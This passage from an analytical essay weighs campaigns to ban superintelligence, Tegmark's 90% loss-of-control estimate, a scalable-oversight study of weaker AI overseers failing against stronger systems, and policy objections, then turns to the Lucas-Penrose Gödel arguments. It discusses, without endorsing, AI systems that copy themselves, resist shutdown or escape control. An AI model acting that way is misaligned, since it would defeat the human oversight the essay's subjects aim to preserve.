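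The third document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is much longer. Published in March, it repeats the demand for a prohibition and adds an off-switch for powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. But most of it covers other matters. Companies would have to test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts before releasing them, and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for a human's. AI would get no legal personhood, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, counts 33 principles, which the coalition wrote in workshops and ratified in New Orleans. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies support the declaration. The institute was also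 spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states.

This breadth brought the campaign allies and changed its nature. A teachers' union can support rules on chatbots for children without having an opinion on recursive self-improvement. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorsed the declaration's spirit but added its own statement about collective bargaining and displaced workers. The list of supporters is therefore good evidence that many groups want AI regulated, but it only weakly suggests that they share Tegmark's estimate of the danger. Tegmark acknowledged that supporters of the 2025 statement had different concerns. He said Mullen worried about losing control, while religious leaders objected to superintelligence as an affront to human dignity.

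### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Tegmark told The Guardian that AI companies should calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before releasing one. He called this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, the Nobel-winning physicist who helped lead the wartime atomic bomb project. He said it was not enough for companies to say they felt good about it. The newspaper reported that Tegmark's own calculation put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence at 90%.

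The wartime worry began in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. A bomb might therefore start reactions whose heat started more, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take the question to Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later head of the laboratory's theoretical division, worked on the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he recalls in an interview with Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

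The calculation compares how fast hot nitrogen produces energy through nuclear reactions with how fast the hot air loses it. The air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and the radiation escapes through the transparent air. If production is faster than loss, the burning region heats the air around it and the fire spreads; otherwise it goes out. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a report that remained classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Where they did not know how readily nitrogen reacts, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger.

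Even so, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the report's abstract, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures. The report dates from 1946, the year after the Trinity test of the first bomb, and it still called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked enough experimental support. Bethe remembered the question as settled before the test.

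The physicists compared one energy with another and arrived at a safety margin. The origin of the famous odds is less clear. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said he had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster. Horgan gives those odds as slightly less than one in three million, and Nautilus gives them as three in one million. Tegmark and his students, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000, about 90 times Horgan's figure.

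Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Time reported that Bethe had once told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but he later insisted that it was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities". If Bethe was right, nobody at Los Alamos needed the probability that Tegmark named his constant after.

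Nuclear physicists could also get things badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and the designers had wrongly assumed that only one would react. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

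Bravo's designers made a best estimate, so one neglected reaction was enough to ruin it. The ignition report could tolerate large errors because Teller and his colleagues asked whether the air would burn even under pessimistic assumptions. But pessimism about the known reactions doesn't protect against one that nobody has thought of, and with AI such unforeseen dangers may be the more serious problem.

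Tegmark instead bases his 90% on *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three MIT students. The paper models human control of AI as a series of contests between weaker AI overseers and the stronger systems they supervise. It proposes using the overseers' failure rate to estimate the real risk once researchers have studied more realistic settings. In the debate, he said that control failed 92% of the time in the most optimistic scenario.

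Physicists at Los Alamos could rely on measured quantities such as the electric charge of a nucleus, which is the same in a laboratory and in a fireball. Nobody has measured anything comparable for AI. How often an overseer wins depends on which contest the researchers choose and how far its opponent outclasses it, and we don't know whether winning such a contest is much like escaping from a company's control. The percentage depends on all of this. It applies to one method of control under the model's assumptions, and other methods might do better or worse. It is also the probability of losing control, which need not mean extinction. Tegmark himself gives over 90% only for a world without regulation, and he says he is quite optimistic about avoiding that world.

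Tegmark's demand that companies publish a calculation is easier to defend than his own number. He compares it with the rule that the builder of a nuclear reactor must show that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can calculate this because pumps and valves fail often enough to provide statistics, but no such record exists for superintelligence. Still, if a company could not produce any calculation, regulators would learn how little it knew. Tegmark has invited anyone with a better method of control to publish it so that others can look for flaws.

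### Tyson's treaty

Tyson's podcast, StarTalk, had given sceptics plenty of airtime. His guest on the episode *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker* was a science writer with a doctorate in computational cosmology. Becker dismissed the singularity, the supposed moment when AI improves so fast that it gains almost godlike powers, as science fiction. He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that a computer can keep increasing. He also mocked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he said gives its staff no retirement plans because it thinks the end is near. Tyson did not necessarily share Becker's opinions, but listeners would have had little reason to expect him to side with the institute.

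At the Asimov debate in March 2026, Tyson told the audience that he had to agree with Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first recalled how computers that won at chess, and then Siri, Apple's voice assistant, had amazed people and soon become ordinary. He expected most AI to go the same way, and he wanted to keep the new medicines it would bring. But he called AI that surpasses all human intelligence "lethal" and said everyone should agree by treaty not to build it. Tegmark draws the same line between useful tools and superintelligence.

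This position is compatible with Becker's point that intelligence is not a single number, which Tegmark also accepts. A machine that beat people at research, persuasion and engineering separately would still be dangerous. But Becker's point makes the line harder to draw, because an AI might be far ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others.

Tyson bases his hope for a treaty on his claim that fear of mutual destruction made the nuclear powers negotiate. But by the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked, and the world's stock of warheads still kept growing until the mid-1980s. Their treaties mostly limited weapons that both sides already had. Tyson wants countries to give up a technology before anyone has it. That may be easier, because no army depends on it yet, or harder, because nobody has seen what it does.

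Public outcry over fallout from the Castle Bravo test contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Frightened people can therefore help produce a treaty, but this one took nine years and followed an accident with visible victims. Tyson expects governments to act on AI as the dangers become "more and more real". That could work if weaker systems cause alarming accidents first, but it would fail if the first convincing demonstration were a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

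The analogy with mutual assured destruction also fails because a nuclear attacker would die from the victim's retaliation, whereas the builder of a superintelligence might face no retaliation and would die because its own machine escaped. If every government believed this, a treaty would need little enforcement, since cheating would be suicidal. But a government that thought it could control the machine would have a reason to build it. Soares told the same audience that stopping the race would be easier than nuclear arms control. That is plausible only if governments come to share his view of the danger, and Schmidt, on the same panel, thought a superintelligence could be contained. Even so, Schmidt named recursive self-improvement as a red line at which humanity would have to decide what to allow.

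### Dean Ball's objections

Ball helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so he knows more than Tegmark about turning a sentence into policy. In their debate, he granted that no law of physics rules out dangerous AI. He first objected that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and any definition would probably also ban systems we want. As an example, he imagined an AI that had solved the open problems of mathematics and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous.

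Tegmark answered that the law need not mention superintelligence. It could list outcomes that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require a company to convince independent experts that its system would not cause them. He pointed out that the FDA makes drug manufacturers measure side effects, rather than banning drugs by describing every possible birth defect. This is a good answer to the problem of definition, but it replaces the proposal to prohibit a whole class of systems with one to license them individually. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

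Ball did not like licensing much better. Aviation regulators, he said, check things such as the alloy in a turbine blade and do not ask the maker to prove that the aircraft will never crash. A general-purpose AI has no obvious list of parts to check, so the regulator would need very broad powers, and people whose jobs or profits were at risk would use those powers to block useful systems. He also warned that rules preserve the assumptions of the people who write them. The FDA tests drugs on large populations because its founders assumed a disease was the same in every patient, which now hinders treatments designed for one person.

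Tegmark replied that Ball wanted to reform the FDA, not close it. He argued that societies can learn from accidents with cars but not with hydrogen bombs, because one mistake is too many. Ball preferred to let courts award damages and to write standards as experience accumulated. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead, and Ball conceded that liability does not help in that case.

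Ball's fear of monopoly is harder to answer. Researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so a ban would need an exception for some approved group. That group, perhaps a cartel of governments, would have the world's most powerful technology to itself. Tegmark's comparison with laboratories that study dangerous viruses suggests a partial reply, since governments license many of those laboratories under strict rules. But the builders of a controllable superintelligence would gain much more power over other people than a successful virus laboratory does.

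On China, Ball doubted that other countries would cooperate and thought slowing down alone would hurt the United States. Tegmark distinguished a race for economic and military dominance, which countries can win with tools they control, from a race to release an uncontrolled superintelligence first. He called the second a "suicide race" and did not believe that the Chinese Communist Party would let a company build something that could overthrow it. His evidence was a story from Musk, who said he had warned Chinese officials of this in 2023 and seen long faces. China's first AI regulations came within a month. The party's motive is believable, but a secondhand anecdote can't show that the conversation had any effect.

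They also disagreed about self-improvement. Ball observed that people have long used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and no such loop has ever accelerated out of control. Tegmark said that people had always been part of the loop and slowed it down, and that without them progress could resemble a nuclear explosion, in which one splitting atom leads to two, then four, then eight. That happens only when each fission triggers more than one other on average. Physicists can measure this number for uranium, but the corresponding number for AI is unknown.

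The dispute is mostly about probability. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at 90%. These are somewhat different events, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap. The drawbacks Ball describes are real on either estimate. They might be a reason to wait if the risk is 0.01%, but almost everyone would accept them if it were anything near 90%.

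### AlgorithmWatch's objections

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates the effects of automated decisions, criticises the campaigners although it wants more regulation of AI, because it thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts from regulation. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, name the Future of Life Institute among the influential organisations in the field, but they mainly criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions.

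They object first to technological determinism, which treats superintelligence as inevitable. This criticism fits some company executives but not Aguirre, who calls superhuman AI "far from inevitable". Asking governments to prohibit it makes sense only if it can be prevented.

Their charge of false precision is more damaging. Loi and colleagues distinguish observed frequencies, such as those of coin tosses, from personal judgments about events that have never happened, and they argue that expressing the judgments mathematically hides our ignorance. The Compton constant is open to this criticism, because a newspaper reader who sees "90%" next to the story of the first atomic bomb will suppose that the two calculations are equally solid. Tegmark could reply that anyone who decides to go ahead is also relying on a probability, and that it is better to state it openly. That justifies publishing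 an estimate with its assumptions, but a single percentage in a headline omits them.

Loi and colleagues also think that concern about extinction only looks neutral. If a planner multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations, the result outweighs any harm to people alive now, so discrimination and workers' conditions never take priority. Tegmark thinks the danger is likely and close, so the lives of people now living would be reason enough to act, without counting future generations. The 2026 declaration, which came out six months after the AlgorithmWatch paper, also covers harms that chatbots already cause and would make developers legally liable for them.

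The paper's last complaint is that worrying about the distant future suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. That may be true of a company that pays for safety research while it continues to build AI. But a prohibition on superintelligence would stop the companies from making what several of them say they are working towards.

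## Penrose's first argument from Gödel's theorem and the consistency objection

Hawking and Tegmark assumed that a machine could in principle do whatever a human brain does. Penrose thinks no computer could, and his main reason is a theorem about arithmetic that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If Penrose is right, a computer will never understand mathematics as people do, whatever its speed or program.

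Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge in the early 1950s, in a logic course he attended out of general interest. Penrose (1996) recalls that his earlier view was probably close to "strong AI", which holds that the mind is a program running on the brain, and that the theorem turned him against it. He presented his argument to the public in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), but most logicians think it fails.

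### Formal systems and Gödel's two theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, which is about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In its notation S(x) is the number after x, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we start with S(0) + S(0). This equals S(S(0) + 0) by the second axiom, and that equals S(S(0)), which is 2, by the first. A computer can check such a proof by comparing strings of symbols, without using their meaning. It can also list all the system's theorems by working through every possible proof in turn.

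A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language, including 0 = 1. A system is complete if it can prove or disprove every sentence in its language. In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to put mathematics into a complete formal system that mathematicians could prove consistent. Gödel showed that this is impossible even for arithmetic.

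Gödel first gave every sentence and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and a sentence about numbers can also be a sentence about proofs. For any system F that contains basic arithmetic, he constructed a sentence G(F), the Gödel sentence, which means "no number codes a proof in F of the sentence with code number g", where g is the code number of G(F) itself. G(F) is therefore true exactly when F cannot prove it.

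If F proved G(F), some number p would code the proof. F contains enough arithmetic to check this, so F would also prove that p codes a proof of sentence g, which contradicts G(F). So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), which is what G(F) means, and G(F) is therefore true. This is the main part of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Under an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, F cannot disprove G(F) either, so F is incomplete.

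The second theorem follows because the reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary mathematics that F can carry out. Let Con(F) be the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F. F can prove "if Con(F), then G(F)". If F could also prove Con(F), it could prove G(F) in one more step, which a consistent system can't do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, a review of Penrose's second book, the Stanford logician Solomon Feferman (1995) notes that the converse, "if G(F), then Con(F)", is trivial. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a system that fails to prove even one sentence must be consistent. G(F) and Con(F) are therefore equivalent.

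### Penrose's version with computations

Penrose prefers a version about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer running a program. Some programs never halt. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program searching for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run for ever, but other cases are much harder. If we number all possible programs, we can write C_q(n) for the computation that program q performs on the input n.

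Now suppose that we have a procedure A for recognising computations that never halt. We give A the numbers q and n, and if A halts, that is its signal that C_q(n) never will. A can include every method of proof that mathematicians know. It may fail to reach a verdict in some cases and run on for ever, but it must be sound, which means that it never gives the signal for a computation that does halt. Penrose shows that every such procedure misses something:

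1. Apply A only to cases in which the two numbers are equal, so that it examines what program n does with the number n. A(n, n) then depends on a single number.
2. Every computation that depends on a single number is somewhere on the list of programs. Let this one be program k. Then C_k(n) is the same computation as A(n, n), whatever n is.
3. Let n be k. Then C_k(k) is the same computation as A(k, k).
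4. If A(k, k) halted, it would be signalling that C_k(k) never halts. But they are the same computation, so A would have given a false signal. If A is sound, then, A(k, k) never halts.
5. C_k(k) never halts either, because it is the same computation.

So C_k(k) runs for ever, and A never establishes this, although we have just worked it out. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with programs down the side and inputs along the top, the cases where the program and input have the same number lie on the diagonal. Feferman points out that the result is very close to a general form of Gödel's theorem that the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1943. C_k(k) corresponds to the Gödel sentence, and the soundness of A corresponds to the consistency of F.

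Penrose (1990) cautions that, contrary to a common misreading, nobody has identified a particular computation for which it is impossible to decide whether it halts. For any single computation, either an algorithm that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" gives the right answer. Penrose thinks that knowing which of the two to use takes insight, which no algorithm provides.

### From the theorem to the mind

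The idea that Gödel's theorem separates people from machines is older than Penrose's books. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, traces it to the logician Emil Post, who wrote in 1941 that once someone had made a logic machine, "we" could prove a theorem that it did not prove. Post changed his mind and concluded only that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can.

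The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that a machine has a finite number of parts and works by definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of that person's mind.

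Lucas compared the dispute to a game against a mechanist, someone who believes that minds are machines. The mechanist moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. Alan Turing had already called this sort of victory a "petty triumph", since other machines might be cleverer than the one we had beaten. Lucas replied that he wasn't claiming to be better than all machines at once. The mechanist has to name one machine that is equivalent to a human mind, so Lucas only needs to find one difference between each proposed machine and a mind. That is a fair answer to Turing, provided that Lucas can see that each Gödel sentence is true.

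Penrose's argument is about the methods that mathematicians share, whereas Lucas's is about one person at a time. They also draw different conclusions. Lucas thinks that we explain people's actions by their reasons and natural events by regularities, and that neither kind of explanation can replace the other. Penrose believes that physical brains produce minds, so he infers that physics must contain something that no computer can simulate. He concludes in *Shadows of the Mind* that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. The word "knowably" leaves open the possibility that a mathematician is a computer whose algorithm is unsound, or whose algorithm is sound but cannot be known to be sound.

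### Adding the Gödel sentence as an axiom

The programmer cannot remove this limitation by adding G(F) to F as a new axiom, though that is an obvious response. The enlarged system, F1, can prove G(F), but if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G(F1), which is about proofs that may use the new axiom as well as the old ones. Adding G(F1) gives a system F2 with the same problem. The programmer can even add the whole infinite series at once, with a rule for generating each new sentence from the system before it, but the result is still a formal system, so it too has a Gödel sentence.

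Lucas concluded that the mind can always go one step further than the machine. He is right that no machine built in this way escapes Gödel's theorem, but it is less clear that people can always take the next step. To continue beyond an infinite series, we need names for stages that come after infinitely many others (mathematicians call them transfinite ordinals), and no algorithm can name all the stages we would need. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *Computing the thinkable* (1990) that this limits people as much as machines, since we are finite too. Lucas answers in *The Gödelian Argument* (2003) that when we run out of names, we use ingenuity to invent new ones. He may be right about the next name, but this gives no reason to think human ingenuity never runs out.

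Turing had studied such series in 1939. Feferman explains that Turing proved that adding consistency statements in the right way would eventually let us prove every truth of the form "this computation never halts". No mechanical rule can determine all the right choices in advance. If people could always make them, they would surpass every machine, but nobody has shown that they can.

### The consistency objection

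Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional too, so the mathematician does not yet have an advantage over the machine. To assert G(F) outright, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, which F cannot prove. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection when Lucas first tried out the argument on him, in a bar in Princeton. Lucas granted in his 1961 paper that only the conditional has a formal proof.

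Penrose's version has the same gap in step 4, where the conclusion depends on A being sound. A simple program could work out k from the instructions for A and print "if A is sound, C_k(k) never halts". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made fun of the gap in a review of Penrose's first book. McCarthy (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, recalls that he invented a dialogue in which a program offers to use any formalisation of arithmetic Penrose likes, if Penrose supplies the confidence that it is consistent. Chalmers wrote that we accept Gödel sentences because we have a built-in faith that our mathematical systems are consistent, and that it would not be hard in principle to build the same faith into a machine.

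This faith is very well founded for Peano Arithmetic. Its axioms are simple, and in 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved its consistency using a principle from outside the system. Lucas cites the proof to show that people can know what a system cannot prove about itself. But a computer can follow Gentzen's proof if it uses stronger axioms, such as those of set theory, and someone must then establish that those axioms are consistent. To surpass every machine, people would have to know the consistency of a system that contained all the mathematics they accept. The logician George Boolos, commenting on Penrose's summary of his first book, doubted that anyone can know this. He asked whether we can see that 0 = 1 is not the last line of some long and ingenious proof, perhaps using ideas that nobody has thought of yet.

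Adding a single statement to Peano Arithmetic can produce a system whose consistency is very hard to know. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, considers adding the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain search for a counterexample never halts. If it is true, the enlarged system is consistent. If it is false, the search finds a counterexample that Peano Arithmetic can verify, so the enlarged system contradicts itself. To know that the system is consistent, we would therefore have to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew in 2018 and which thinking about Gödel's theorem did not help to establish.

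Lucas and Penrose could answer that an ideal mathematician would eventually have found a proof. Koellner replies that anyone who could determine whether any given system is consistent could also determine whether any given computation halts, which Turing proved no machine can do. To assume from the start that ideal mathematicians can do this is to assume the conclusion that they can do something no machine can.

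Someone can think he sees that a system is consistent and be wrong, as the German logician Gottlob Frege was. Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from a few laws of logic, and he published the first volume of his system in 1893. One of his laws implied that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that satisfy it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Frege's law implied that this set exists, but it would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, so his system was inconsistent.

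A mathematician in 1900 who trusted Frege's laws and somehow knew Gödel's theorem would have constructed the system's Gödel sentence and concluded that it was true but unprovable in the system. He would have been as sure that the system was sound as we are about Peano Arithmetic. But Frege's system is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including its Gödel sentence. That sentence means that it has no proof in the system, so it is false.

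Paul Benacerraf, a philosopher at Princeton, added another objection in 1967, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* summarises. Nobody can write down the Gödel sentence of a system without knowing in detail how the system works. If human mathematical ability follows a program, that program may be far too complicated for us to find its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him find it. They might well, but he would still need to know that the program was consistent.

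Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. According to Koellner, he was convinced that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. In a 1951 lecture he accepted that some finite rule might produce all the mathematics that people can ever prove. If so, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct.

### Are mathematicians' considered beliefs sound?

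Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but he says that his argument is about what they can perceive in principle. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that errors can survive for years, citing Frege's system and Alfred Kempe's faulty proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that Kempe's attempt even supplied an important part of the proof that succeeded in 1976. He argues that there must be an impersonal standard of correctness, because errors can only be measured against one. He restricts his claim to statements that a given computation never halts, to avoid disputes about infinite sets. He also says that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would be undermined.

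The warning is exaggerated. Russell's paradox made engineers' calculations no less reliable. Feferman reports that, as far as logicians can tell, all the mathematics used in science fits into systems whose consistency follows from that of Peano Arithmetic. A contradiction in a much stronger set theory would shock mathematicians, but physicists could carry on with their work.

Machines can correct their errors too. Lucas wrote that a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results, but this is not true for the statements Penrose has in mind. A program could start by labeling every computation as never halting, then run them all, a few steps of each at a time, and correct the label of any that halts. For each computation, it ends up with the right label, including C_k(k), which defeats procedure A. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because at every stage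 some of the labels are still wrong, and there is no general way to tell which ones the program will have to correct.

Penrose asks how mathematicians could come close to an ideal that is beyond computation if they were only computers. This simple program comes close to such an ideal, because its list of the computations that halt gets closer and closer to being correct, even though no algorithm can decide in advance which ones halt. Penrose's argument therefore requires more than mathematicians' ability to correct their mistakes. They must also be able to know, at some point, that no mistakes remain, and Frege was confident of this without knowing it.

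Lucas has a different defence, which he explains by analogy with the two rounds of examinations that Oxford students take. In the first, Lucas rejects the machine as a model of the mind unless the mechanist can vouch for its consistency. If the mechanist does so, the machine goes on to the second examination and fails, because Lucas now knows that its Gödel sentence is true and the machine cannot prove it. But a mechanist may not know whether his machine is consistent, just as nobody knew in 2018 whether Koellner's example was. If he does vouch for it, Lucas has learned of its consistency from him, and a machine could use the same information, since F itself derives G(F) in one step when given Con(F) as an extra premise.

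Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas thought this absurd, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and sane people are not prepared to say just anything. When we notice that we have contradicted ourselves, he wrote, we withdraw one of the two statements. But an inconsistency can stay hidden for a long time. Krajewski compares it to a bug in a large program that works well in normal use. He finds it very implausible that people are hopelessly inconsistent, but he does not think we can rule it out with certainty. The argument fails either way, because our Gödel sentence is false if we are inconsistent, and if we are consistent, we may still be machines that cannot prove it.

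By 1996 Penrose accepted that an unsound or unknowable algorithm was logically possible, and he asked whether either was plausible. This is much weaker than a proof. In his first book he had argued that an unknowable algorithm would not fit the way mathematicians work. He wrote that they reduce each step of a proof to something simple and obvious rather than bow to obscure rules. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, in *An undefended flank*, replied that this does not follow, because each line of a proof can be easy to check even if the process by which a brain finds and accepts it is too complicated for anyone to survey.

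Penrose's other reason comes from evolution. An algorithm that captured all of human mathematics would have to be right about questions far beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions made no difference to our ancestors' survival. So he thinks natural selection must have favoured a general ability to understand. This is plausible, but a general ability to learn and reason could also be computational, and it need not be infallible.

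### Feferman's review

Feferman found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, the most instructive of which concerns adding Gödel sentences. Penrose wrote that if F is consistent, it remains consistent when we add either G(F) or its negation. This is correct for the negation, because F cannot prove G(F), but it can fail for G(F) itself. Feferman's counterexample starts with Peano Arithmetic and adds the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. The resulting system F is consistent, because Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the new axiom. G(F) amounts to the statement that F is consistent, which implies that Peano Arithmetic, as part of F, is consistent too. Adding G(F) to F therefore produces a system that proves Peano Arithmetic consistent, although one of its axioms states the opposite. To be sure that adding G(F) preserves consistency,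 we also need to know that F never proves that a computation halts when it doesn't.

Penrose made another error about omega-consistency, a stronger property than consistency. A system is not omega-consistent if it proves that some number has a certain property but also proves, separately for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks the property. Penrose thought that "F is omega-consistent" was equivalent to a statement that some computation never halts. But one halting run is enough to refute such a statement, whereas showing that a system is not omega-consistent may take infinitely many proofs. Feferman called the notion a red herring because Penrose needed only ordinary consistency.

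He also complained that Penrose used "sound" in two senses. Sometimes it meant only that F never wrongly proves that a computation runs for ever, which for these systems is the same as consistency, and sometimes it meant that F proves nothing false about numbers. Gödel's theorem requires only the weaker property, but Penrose relied on the stronger one when he argued that we know a system to be sound because we understand what its axioms are about. Feferman answered that we can become confident of a system's consistency in other ways, such as deriving it from the consistency of a system we have better reasons to trust. He added that it is far from clear what the axioms of set theory are about. Gödel said in the 1930s that taking them as descriptions of a real world of sets did not even produce the conviction that they were consistent.

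Feferman thought that so many errors should make readers cautious, and he suspected that Penrose's scholarship might be even weaker in fields further from his own. But he did not think the errors alone defeated the argument, since Penrose could correct them and argue exactly as before. Penrose accepted the corrections and changed later printings of the book. He said he usually gathers a few key points from other people's work, thinks about them alone, and returns to the literature only much later. This habit may have worked well in physics, but it was risky in a field where specialists had been discussing the same argument for thirty years. To his credit, he then answered his critics in detail, as Levy and Varley ask of trespassers.

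Feferman was himself convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this conviction. He thought it ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians search mechanically, generating one proof after another until they happen to reach the desired theorem. In his view, they depend on insight, experience and inspiration, for which there are no general rules.

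That is a good description of mathematicians, but it counts only against programs that work through every proof in order. A neural network that has learned which steps look promising does not do this, although a computer carries out all its calculations. Chalmers had already made this point in 1990, when he argued that thinking might be computational at a level far below anything we notice when we think.

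Penrose complained that almost every reviewer, including Feferman, had overlooked the main new argument of *Shadows of the Mind*, in which a mathematician supposes that he is a particular machine and tries to derive a contradiction. Chalmers was the exception, and in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) he found this argument much more interesting than Penrose's first.

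## Penrose's second argument and what logicians proved about it

Penrose's first argument works only if mathematicians can know that a system as powerful as their own reasoning is consistent. He designed the second to avoid this requirement. In it, the mathematician supposes that the system is his own reasoning and trusts it for that reason, without having to examine it. The argument appears near the end of the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, where Penrose also retells it as a dialogue with a robot mathematician.

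### The argument step by step

Let F be a formal system, and let "I am F" be short for the claim that F captures every method of proof that mathematicians could in principle use. In his reply to his critics, Penrose has a mathematician reason roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F' be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On my supposition the new axiom is true, and adding a true axiom to a sound system leaves it sound. So F' is sound.
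4. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence G(F') is true, and F' cannot prove it.
5. I have now proved that if I am F, then G(F') is true. F contains all my methods, so F can prove this conditional too. F' has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can prove G(F') in one more step.
6. F' both can and cannot prove G(F'). My supposition was therefore false, and I am not F.

The same reasoning would exclude any other formal system, and so any computer program. The argument would still apply even if F were a simulation of a whole brain, with billions of instructions that nobody could check.

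Chalmers first presented the argument with a stronger supposition, "I know that I am F". That version shows only that we could never discover which system we are, though we might still be one. Penrose answered that he needs only "I am F". If he is right, we are not identical to any system anyone could specify, whether or not we would ever believe we were.

### A contradiction without a machine

Chalmers could find no obvious error in the argument, but he came to distrust the second step, in which the mathematician is certain that his own methods are sound. He showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself. His proof is about a reasoner who knows basic arithmetic and meets four conditions, where "believes" means believes with the certainty of a proof:

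- If she can establish a statement, she can establish that she believes it.
- She knows that she believes whatever follows by simple logic from her other beliefs.
- She knows that whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it.
- She is certain that she does not believe a contradiction.

Gödel's technique supplies a sentence S that is true exactly when she does not believe S. She can reason that if she believed S, she would also believe that she doesn't believe S, because the two are equivalent. She would also believe that she does believe S, which would be a contradiction. She is certain that she believes no contradictions, so she concludes that she doesn't believe S. This conclusion is equivalent to S, so she has established S, and by the first condition she can establish that she believes it, which contradicts her conclusion that she doesn't.

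The proof does not depend on whether the reasoner is a computer. If two of three assumptions already produce a contradiction without the third, the contradiction is no evidence against the third. Penrose rejected the assumption "I am F", but Chalmers concludes that we should instead give up the certainty that our reasoning is sound. It may well be sound, but we cannot know this in the unassailable way that the argument requires.

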